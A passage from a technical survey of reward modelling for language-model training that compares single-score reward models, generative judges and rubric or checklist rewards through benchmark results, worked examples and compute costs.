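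Safe RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF combine their scores during policy training, so the weights can change when a policy becomes too harmful or serves a group poorly. ArmoRM fixes its weights for each prompt before policy training. If a policy learns to raise one score at the expense of the others, a developer can detect the problem by checking ArmoRM's separate scores, but then has to intervene manually.

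## Experiments with judges that reason in writing

ArmoRM and the other preference models described so far read an answer and output numbers directly. A generative reward model, also called a judge, first writes an assessment and then gives a score or names the better answer. This lets it work through the problem in writing. For example, it can solve an equation itself before comparing two solutions to it.

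### From a written assessment to a reward

A judge keeps the output layer that a single-score model replaces, so it can still write text and build on what it has written. It reads a prompt, one or more answers, and instructions. Its text ends with a score or verdict in a fixed format, which a program extracts. A score such as 7 out of 10 can serve directly as the reward, but a verdict such as "A is better" covers only one pair, so developers have to combine many verdicts into a win rate or run a tournament.

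The simplest way to get a judge is to prompt an existing model. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt with instructions to write a short explanation followed by A, B or C, where C means a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. Prompting needs no preference data, but the judgments then depend on the model's existing standards for a good answer.

The alternative is to train the judge by reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. It reads a pair of answers that already has a preference label and writes several assessments. Each assessment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if not, so nobody has to label the assessments themselves.

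In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters this way. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet assess about 8,700 pairs. Claude got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, so they gave OpenAI's o3 the right verdicts and asked it to correct those assessments. The judges learned to imitate the resulting examples, then practised on another 64,000 pairs. They are instructed to solve reasoning problems before comparing the answers, and to write their own weighted criteria for other questions.

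On the original RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% with prompting alone and 89.5% after reinforcement learning. Adding the instructions raised the score to 90.8%, and training the model to imitate the examples before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on labelled pairs, which single-score models are also trained on.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning helps the judge. A model trained on the same pairs to give only a verdict averaged 77.4% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for the full judge. But the two models also differed in training method, and the full judge had learned from assessments by stronger models. The writing therefore probably contributed at most 3.8 points.

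### DeepSeek-GRM step by step

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that can score any number of answers at once. For each question, it writes the principles that matter, critiques the answers against them, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained it in four steps:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each set of answers three times in this format.
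2. The researchers discarded judgements that failed to give the best answer the highest score. They also dropped questions that the model got right all three times, because these were too easy. For some questions, they revealed the best answer in advance to get a usable judgement.
3. A Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters learned to imitate 186,000 of the remaining judgements, along with about a million general examples of following instructions.
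4. The model then practised with GRPO on 237,000 examples, writing four judgements of each. A judgement earned 1 if the best answer had the highest score, with no tie, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose three of the four judgements are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which GRPO turns into about 0.58 for each right judgement and −1.73 for the wrong one. The model becomes more likely to write the principles and criticisms that led to the right scores. If all four judgements are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question.

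An earlier test suggests why the principles need training. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on difficult chat questions barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, it rose to 77.8%. This result exaggerates the benefit because they chose the principles using the right answers to the same questions, but it suggests that GPT-4o could write useful principles without being able to identify them.

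Repeated sampling improves the finished judge's results. The judge writes up to 32 separate judgements, with the answers in a new random order each time, and adds up each answer's scores. Suppose three judgements give answer A scores of 7, 8 and 6, and answer B scores of 7, 6 and 7. The first judgement is a tie, but A wins by 21 to 20 in total. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 have 289 possible totals.

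Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a judgement is correct, and added up only the 16 judgements out of 32 that it rated highest. This filter is itself a single-score model, because it reads a written judgement and returns one number.

### DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 against single-score models

Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model on the same Gemma 2 base, using the compatible part of the data from the fourth step. The table gives percentage accuracy on four benchmarks. PPE Preference contains human votes from Chatbot Arena, and PPE Correctness contains questions with checkable answers. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of situation.

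| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, total of 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The judge has the higher average, but the Bradley-Terry model was better at predicting human votes, even against 32 filtered judgements. The Bradley-Terry model's 3.6-point lead over a single judgement is far too large to be chance, since that test had 10,200 pairs. The judge had an advantage in training because it learned from DeepSeek-V2.5's judgements and the general examples as well as the labelled answers.

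The judge did worst on code, where it picked the correct program 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. The Bradley-Terry model was right 68.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single-score model can pick up hidden features of a correct solution, whereas a judge has to check the solution by reasoning and may not be able to. When they gave the judge a reference answer, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%.

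The measured benefit of voting depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that voting over 32 judgements raised the average by 3.1 points over a single randomly sampled judgement, which scored 67.9%. But a single judgement generated by always choosing the most likely next token scored 69.9%. Compared with that, 32 judgements add 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter.

RM-R1's results depend heavily on its size. The table compares the best version at two sizes with published single-score models.

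| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Single score | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| RM-R1, 7B | Judge | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | Single score | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Single score | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Judge | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |

The small judge scores lower than the small single-score model. The large judge has a higher average than either large single-score model, but its advantage over INF-ORM comes entirely from RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects small errors in content and is unaffected by differences in style. On that benchmark's mathematics questions, RM-R1 scored 91.8%, compared with a previous best of 73%.

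Some of this gap may come from the training data. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork dataset, mostly mathematics and code, the rejected answers always contained a particular formatting token and the chosen ones never did. They removed this part before training RM-R1. A reward model trained on the full dataset could have learned to detect the token instead of the errors, which would hurt it most on mathematics and code.

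### Scoring one answer at a time

RM-R1 compares two answers at a time, which takes a lot of compute when a policy produces many. In *IRPM* (ICML 2026), Song, Xie and colleagues used pairs of answers to train a judge that can score each answer separately. The paper's lay summary gives the example of 100 answers, which need nearly 5,000 pairwise judgements but only 100 separate scores.

For each training pair, the judge writes four critiques of the chosen answer and four of the rejected one, without seeing the two together. Each critique ends with a score from 0 to 10. A score for the chosen answer gets a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected answer's mean score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer gets 1 if it is below the chosen answer's mean score.

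Suppose the chosen answer receives 8, 7, 6 and 5, with a mean of 6.5, and the rejected answer receives 7, 6, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5. The chosen answer's 8, 7 and 6 each earn 1, and its 5 earns −1 because it isn't above the rejected mean. Of the rejected answer's scores, only the 7 earns −1, because it isn't below the chosen mean. If people called the chosen answer "much better", the method requires a margin of more than one point, so the chosen answer's 6 and the rejected answer's 6 also earn −1.

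Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge with the average of σ(chosen score − rejected score), which is closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, but training collapsed. This reward keeps rising as the gap between the two scores widens, even after the chosen response scores higher, so the judge pushed its scores towards the extremes.

IRPM's training data consisted of about 21,000 human comparisons from the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, excluding pairs in which one answer was only slightly better. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter version with J1, a pairwise judge built on the same Qwen3 model. The PPE score in the table is the average of the scores on its two parts.

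| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, prompted | 76.8 | 68.9 | 85.2 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
| IRPM, one score | 79.6 | 74.6 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| IRPM, mean of eight scores | 84.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 71.7 | 81.4 |
| J1, pairwise | 90.3 | 71.4 | 93.6 | 71.8 | 81.8 |

With one score per answer, IRPM was 4.6 points behind J1 on average. Averaging eight scores per answer raised its result by 4.2 points, nearly closing the gap. Scoring answers separately can produce ties, as it does when people rate answers one by one. IRPM gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs when it scored each answer once, and averaging eight scores reduced this to 0.47%. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking ties accounts for a little over 2 of the 4.2 points, and the rest comes from more accurate scores.

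Song and colleagues measured how long it took to train three preference models on the same base model and hardware, and then to train a policy with each.

| Preference model | Training the preference model | Training the policy | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

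IRPM took longer to train than RM-R1, but it shortened the first policy run by more than the extra training time. The Bradley-Terry model took the least time at every stage, and its total of 59 hours is less than half of IRPM's 129. In this set-up, comparing answers in pairs added more to the scoring time than writing critiques did.

In a separate experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions with right answers. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with IRPM, and to 56.6% with the mean of four scores. The policy trained with the mean of four scores beat one trained with RM-R1, and both beat one trained with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. Skywork, a single-score model, was older and built on a different base model, so the experiment can't show how much the written critiques helped.

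### Learning from people's written critiques

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so reinforcement learning on verdicts alone rewards many bad assessments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but it does so because of the answer's structure and says both answers are accurate. According to the human critique, the second answer contains historical errors.

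To measure how common this is, they compared judges' critiques with human-written critiques of the same pairs in HelpSteer3. By this test, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a judge could notice a real fault that the human critique didn't mention.

Song and colleagues got a more favourable result for IRPM when they asked GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to check 1,000 of its critiques. The two models approved 96% for factual accuracy and 86% for relevance to the score. But Wang and colleagues found that language models are poor at checking critiques without a human-written one for comparison. Of 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled, GPT-5-mini judged 24 correctly without a human critique and 42 with one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 36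 and 45. The approval rates for IRPM are therefore weak evidence that its critiques are sound.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to reward a judge for giving the same reasons as people:

- 0 if the verdict is wrong;
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique doesn't match the human one;
- 1 + λ if both are right, where λ is a constant of at most 1.

GPT-5-mini checks whether the judge's critique matches the person's. It extracts the main points from each and computes the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that the person also made with the share of the person's points that the judge also made. If the person made two points and the judge made three, two matches give an F1 of 0.8, and the judge receives the bonus. One match gives an F1 of 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

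Few datasets contain human critiques, so the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for pairs without them. They kept updating MetaRM during training because the judge's style of critique changed and a fixed version's predictions became less accurate. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

The bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven scores.) The effect on policy training was larger. The researchers trained one policy with this judge and another with a judge rewarded only for verdicts. Four language models compared the two policies' answers and on average preferred the first policy's 52.3% of the time and the second's 39.4%, with the rest ties. The first policy's answers were also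 shorter, so the four models' usual bias towards longer answers can't explain the result. The extra rewards made each training step 26% slower for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% slower for the 32-billion-parameter one.

### Whether judges are better than single-score models

Lambert's textbook says that on benchmarks generative judges "tend to be behind existing reward models", citing work mostly from 2024. Wang and colleagues say that judges are more accurate and generalise better, and results from NVIDIA support them. Song and colleagues quote NVIDIA's figures for two 70-billion-parameter models trained on its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. The judge averaged 78.9% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the Bradley-Terry model 73.7%. Song and colleagues found a similar gap with their own 32-billion-parameter models, where a pairwise judge scored 77.7%, IRPM 77.1% and Bradley-Terry 71.6%.

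Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. On the original RewardBench, Lambert's statement still held for the 2025 judges, as INF-ORM scored 95.1% and beat both J1 and RM-R1. Judges do best on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which contain many questions where working through the problem exposes a mistake. On the human votes in PPE Preference, neither type is consistently better. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3%, ahead of J1 at 66.8% and IRPM with eight scores at 66.1%. But ArmoRM scored only 60.6%, and the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model only 56.6%.

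The comparison also depends on model size. On Wang and colleagues' seven benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4%, well behind an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 68.7%. Their 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, slightly ahead of INF-ORM at 71.8%. They conclude that judges gain more from size than single-score models do. This is plausible, but the small judge started from a model that scored only 52.1% when prompted, and the single-score models of different sizes came from different developers, so size may not explain the whole difference.

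These comparisons leave out the strongest single-score result, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025). The 2026 papers by Song and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues compare their judges with older single-score models instead. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* models have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 26 million curated pairs. The largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks in the paper, and a version with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average.

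IRPM learned from about 21,000 pairs, less than a thousandth as many as Skywork-Reward-V2, so judges may be the better choice when labels are scarce. The two approaches can also be combined. Language-model judges, guided by human labels, helped curate Skywork's data. The judges ran only during data preparation, and the finished model scores each answer in a single pass.

That saving can be large. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and a judge writes a 1,000-token critique. A 32-billion-parameter judge then processes three times as many tokens as an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and each token takes about four times as much computation, so the judge uses about 12 times as much in total. With eight separate judgements, it uses about 96 times as much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this inefficiency limits the use of judges in large training runs. The evidence doesn't yet show that the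 extra computation is worthwhile for predicting ordinary preferences, but the case for it is much stronger when answers need careful checking.

### Order effects and cycles

A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, as with other models that read two answers together. The prompt that Lambert reproduces includes an instruction to avoid this bias, but that doesn't guarantee the judge will avoid it. Lambert also mentions the common practice of setting the sampling temperature to 0, so that the judge always writes the most likely next token. This makes its verdicts more repeatable but doesn't remove the effect of answer order.

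Running the judge on each pair in both orders reveals position bias. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 85% of the time when it comes first and 65% of the time when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, they will conflict for about 40% of pairs. Where they agree, they will be right about 91% of the time. Developers can treat the conflicting pairs as ties, but this doubles the computation and leaves fewer usable verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM instead shuffles the answers before each judgement, so order effects tend to cancel out. IRPM avoids them completely by reading one answer at a time.

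Judges that write new criteria for each pair, as RM-R1 does for chat questions, can also produce preference cycles, like those researchers built artificially by changing the criterion between pairs. Each assessment could look reasonable, but the cycle would come from the change in criteria and need not reflect people's preferences.

Taking a majority vote over several judgements can also create cycles, just as it can among people who each have a consistent ranking. If three judgements rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Adding scores, as DeepSeek-GRM does, avoids this. If each judgement gives 9, 6 and 3 points to its first, second and third choices, all three answers tie at 18. But DeepSeek-GRM reads several answers together, and Song and colleagues warn that scores from such judges can shift when the other answers change, so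 adding a third answer could reverse the order of the first two.

Cycles matter most when developers use a tournament to turn verdicts into rewards, as Wang and colleagues did when training their policies. In a knockout among three answers that form a cycle, the answer left out of the first match always wins.

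## Experiments with rubrics and checklists

Some judges, such as RM-R1, write new criteria for each pair of answers. With a rubric, someone usually writes the criteria for a prompt in advance, and a judge checks every answer against the same list. A checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the text in Spanish?"

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward for answer y to prompt x as

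r(x, y) = ( w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k ) / ( w₁ + … + w_k ),

where each c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. With one criterion, such as whether a program passes its tests, this is the 0-or-1 reward that developers use for mathematics and code. Such a reward can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Some researchers therefore use rubrics for these subjects too, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining both kinds of reward beat either alone.

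One of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The table checks three invented answers against four criteria adapted from their rubric. It uses the weights Gunjal and colleagues used in training, which are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

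| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the total with the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A beats B by 0.90 to 0.67. But B and C get the same reward, although B recommends the wrong dose and C only leaves out a calculation. Raising the weight on the dose to 3 would separate them, giving B 0.40 and C 0.80. Other ties would remain, such as the one between C and an answer that met the first two criteria and missed the last two.

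Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a fixed formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI had already used written criteria as a reward for safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu and colleagues (2024) broke the company's policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "it contains judgemental language". They wrote rules that rank answers by which statements are true of them. In a simplified rule for requests that the model should refuse, an answer with a short apology and a statement that the model can't help scores 7 points. Each fault, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by a point, and a refusal that includes forbidden content gets the lowest score of 1.

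The researchers fitted a small reward function to these rankings, using only the yes-or-no statements as inputs. They combined it with a reward model trained purely for helpfulness, so the written policy determined only the safety part of the reward.

The rules are the same for every request of a given type, whereas later work uses a separate rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues compared such rubrics with a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and factually correct. The fixed list did worse because general criteria leave out what a particular question requires.

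### Rubrics against ratings from the same judge

*Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini to write them for about 20,000 science prompts, basing both sets on reference answers. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The study compared rubrics with single-score baselines, in which the same judge rated responses from 1 to 10 with or without the reference answer. It didn't compare rubrics with a trained reward model. The rating without a reference is a weak baseline because the judge has to infer what a good medical answer contains. Rubrics beat it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

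A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on another 1,000.

| | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues call the rubric alone significantly better than the rating with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. HealthBench itself grades answers with doctor-written rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on rubrics. The test format can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is smaller.

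Weighting the criteria by importance didn't help. The HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8% when the importance labels were removed, and fell from 37.2% to 34.9% when only the essential criteria were kept. Including criteria that describe common mistakes made no difference either. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because language models are poor at anticipating mistakes, but the wording of the criteria may also have contributed. Their formula adds points when an answer meets such a criterion, so the criterion has to describe avoiding the mistake. However, they instructed the rubric writer to begin these criteria with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describe making the mistake.

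### Checklists against strong reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used trained reward models as baselines. For 130,000 instructions from real chatbot users, small Qwen models wrote answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model turned the ways these answers could fail into a checklist, weighting each item from 0 to 100. They also added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

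The 72-billion-parameter model then rated each answer 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Where a program could check an item, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the program's result counted for half of the item's score. The answer's score was the weighted average over all items. Because the policy was trained with DPO, these scores only determined which of two answers counted as "chosen" and were never used as rewards.

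Both reward models were strong for their time. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked fourth on RewardBench in July 2025. ArmoRM ranked 24th but had worked well in earlier policy training. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers meet explicit requirements, and the other two test general chat ability. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

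| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

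Only checklists improved every result, but the paper's title overstates what the table shows. Checklists did best on the three tests of explicit requirements, which closely resemble checklists, while Skywork did clearly better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard.

The checklist clearly helped, because the same judge without one made the policy worse on all five tests. Letting the model see sample answers when it wrote the checklists also helped. When it worked from the instruction alone, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8 and the IFEval score fell slightly below the untrained policy's.

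Checklists were worse than both reward models at picking the better answer on most of RewardBench, even though training with them produced a policy that followed instructions better. Their accuracy on safety questions was 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that checklists don't replace safety training. They also required a lot of computation, with scoring the answers taking 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Using five ratings per item instead of 25 reduced this to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit.

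### Learning rubrics from preferences

Unlike the two studies above, two 2026 papers learn their criteria from people's choices between answers. Both papers favour criteria that lead a judge to pick the answer people preferred.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-ARROW*, train a rubric writer and a judge, each with 8 billion parameters. The rubric writer reads only the prompt, and the judge scores each answer separately. After learning from examples that GPT-5-mini had helped to label, the two models take turns training on preference pairs:

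- While the judge stays fixed, a rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to score the preferred answer higher, and 0 otherwise. Long or repetitive rubrics incur a penalty.
- While the rubric writer stays fixed, the judge earns a reward when its score for one answer falls on the right side of its average score for the other, much as in IRPM.

Yes-or-no criteria often produce ties, as in 140 of 488 pairs on InFoBench and 115 of 444 on IFBench. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A criterion with a 95% probability of "true" scores 0.90, and one with 55% scores 0.10. With ties counted as half right, this raised accuracy from 78% to 84% on InFoBench, but only from 70% to 71% on IFBench.

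Rubric-ARROW was also one of several preference models used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy trained with it averaged 80.7% on IFEval and won 49.3% of length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 77.9% and 45.6% for the policy trained with a 2024 Skywork model. Rubric-ARROW therefore did better than Skywork even on AlpacaEval, the general chat test on which checklists had lost to Skywork.

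*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from the differences between two answers. A large model analyses the preferred and the rejected answer, quoting the relevant text, and writes a few criteria that explain the choice. The researchers keep the criteria only if a judge using them picks the preferred answer. About 3,000 examples were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics.

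An ordinary Qwen3 judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks without a rubric and 85.8% with these rubrics. It averaged only 79.0% when the rubric writer was trained on criteria written without the analysis of differences. In one case, the judge without a rubric preferred a long company summary that broke off in mid-sentence. It chose the short summary when given a rubric that required a complete summary without unrequested headings.

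Those two criteria would be hard to write from the prompt alone. The CDRRM rubric writer sees both answers, so it may in effect decide which is better and then write criteria to match. Checking that the criteria lead to the right choice doesn't show that they are people's reasons for it, just as a judge's correct verdict can come with a flawed critique. Liu and colleagues also didn't train a policy with their rubrics.

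### Checking answers singly or comparing them

A judge can score each answer separately against the criteria or compare two answers on each criterion. Jiang and colleagues tried both methods with prompted models. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and a small Gemini model judged, average accuracy was 71.3% for comparing answers and 42.1% for scoring them separately. The 42.1% is below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as errors. When Qwen3-8B both wrote the rubrics and judged, the gap was only 1.6 points. Rubric-ARROW scores answers separately and reached 73.1%, so training and finer-grained scores can make up for much of the disadvantage.

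Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use comparisons throughout, with a judge that has had no special training:

1. The judge lists the main differences between two answers.
2. Following a general guideline, it writes weighted criteria that address those differences.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to 2 if it is much better.
4. A program takes the weighted average.

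With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of 1, −2 and 2, the result is (3 − 4 + 2) / 6, or 0.17, which slightly favours the first answer. During policy training, the system compares each answer with one chosen at random from the group to avoid judging every pair. It then adds or subtracts points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

People's preferences affect this system mainly through the guideline. Jia and colleagues searched for edits to the guideline that made the judge agree more often with human labels on about 2,000 pairs. The search raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%.

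Comparing answers instead of scoring them separately raised a 235-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on human votes from 76.2% to 82.3%. On JudgeBench, which tests difficult reasoning, it made little difference (91.6% against 90.9%).

Jia and colleagues also compare their rubric-based judge with Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same Qwen3-8B base, a comparison missing from the studies of written judgements. The judge scored higher on RM-Bench (92.4% against 82.6%) and JudgeBench (89.5% against 73.4%). Skywork scored higher on RewardBench 2 (78.2% against 75.1%) and human votes (76.4% against 73.5%). Again, the single-score model was better at predicting people's votes, and the judge was better at finding mistakes.

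In policy training, the average over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a single-score reward model, 69.4 with rubrics applied to single answers, and 71.3 with comparisons. Most of the gain from comparisons over the single-score model came from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The average over the other four benchmarks rose from 74.6 to 75.6. The main text doesn't name the single-score model, so its strength is hard to assess.

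Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, compare every pair among eight answers on each of three to five criteria, which gives each answer a win rate for every criterion. Instead of adding up the win rates, they treat them as coordinates. The reward is

distance from the worst profile / (distance from the worst profile + distance from the best profile),

where the best profile combines the highest value on each criterion and the worst profile the lowest. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and the best and worst win rates on both are 100% and 0%. An answer that wins 60% on each gets 0.60, while one that wins 100% and 20% gets only 0.56, although both average 60%. At low averages the preference reverses, so 80% and 0% gets 0.44 while 40% and 40% gets 0.40. Two answers with mirror-image results, such as 100% and 20% against 20% and 100%, still tie. The weights also depend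 on the current answers. A criterion counts for more if it separates them well and doesn't duplicate another.

The table shows the average over four benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

| How the judge works | How the results become a reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each answer on each criterion | MatrixReward formula | 57.86 |
| Compares pairs on each criterion | Weighted average of win rates | 59.83 |
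| Compares pairs once, using the whole rubric | Overall win rate | 61.79 |
| Compares pairs on each criterion | MatrixReward formula | 63.02 |

Comparing answers added 5.16 points when the formula stayed the same. But one overall comparison per pair did better than a weighted average of separate comparisons for each criterion, so splitting the judgement by criterion helped only with the new formula. The final lead of 1.2 points could be due to chance differences between training runs.

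The same model judged the answers in training and on all four benchmarks, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. Nearly two-thirds of the 5.16-point gain came from AlpacaEval, where the judge compares two answers. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges, where training on comparisons had a large advantage only when the evaluation also used comparisons. MatrixReward's judge processed about 29 times as many tokens as one that gave each answer a single overall score. Asking for all the criteria in one reply cut the number of tokens by 74% but lowered the average benchmark score to 62.23.

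### Whose standards a rubric contains

Unlike a preference model, which predicts what people would choose, a rubric states what a good answer should contain. Rubric methods differ in who decides what that is.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | What they are based on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | OpenAI's researchers | The company's policy |
| Rubrics as Rewards | GPT-4o or o3-mini | Reference answers |
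| Checklists | A 72B Qwen model | The user's instruction and sample answers |
| Rubric-ARROW | A trained 8B model | Preference pairs |
| CDRRM | A trained 8B model that sees both answers | Preference pairs |
| Open Rubric System | The judge, for each pair | A guideline tuned on human-labelled pairs |
| MatrixReward | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The prompt and four ranked answers |

Stating the standards directly can correct for what people overlook. In the earlier example of medical advice, a typing error lowered the score much more than a dangerous dose did. A doctor who writes a rubric can give the dose a far larger weight. The developers of the college chatbot could add a criterion for mentioning the Pell Grant, although 80% of users would vote against it. But the rubric would then reflect the developers' view of what users need, and training would not test whether that view was right.

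Rubrics learned from preference pairs have the opposite weakness. A criterion about the dose helps to reproduce people's choices only if people noticed the dose, so these methods can also learn people's oversights.

If a language model writes the criteria or sets the weights, some of the standards come from the model. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model being trained scores answers on a 329-item rubric and also ranks them. The researchers then choose the weights that best reproduce its rankings. On a test of helpfulness and harmfulness, the resulting rewards for Gemma and Qwen models agreed with established reward models about as often as the established models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS. These comparisons don't measure how well the weights match people's preferences, although the paper notes that researchers could estimate the weights from human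 data instead.

A rubric score also doesn't reflect anything the rubric's author left out. An answer could recommend the right dose of bicarbonate, make a false claim about another drug and still get full marks. Longer lists don't necessarily solve this. When Liu and colleagues removed up to three criteria per example from an existing rubric dataset, where most examples had at least seven, the accuracy of the resulting preference model changed by less than half a point.

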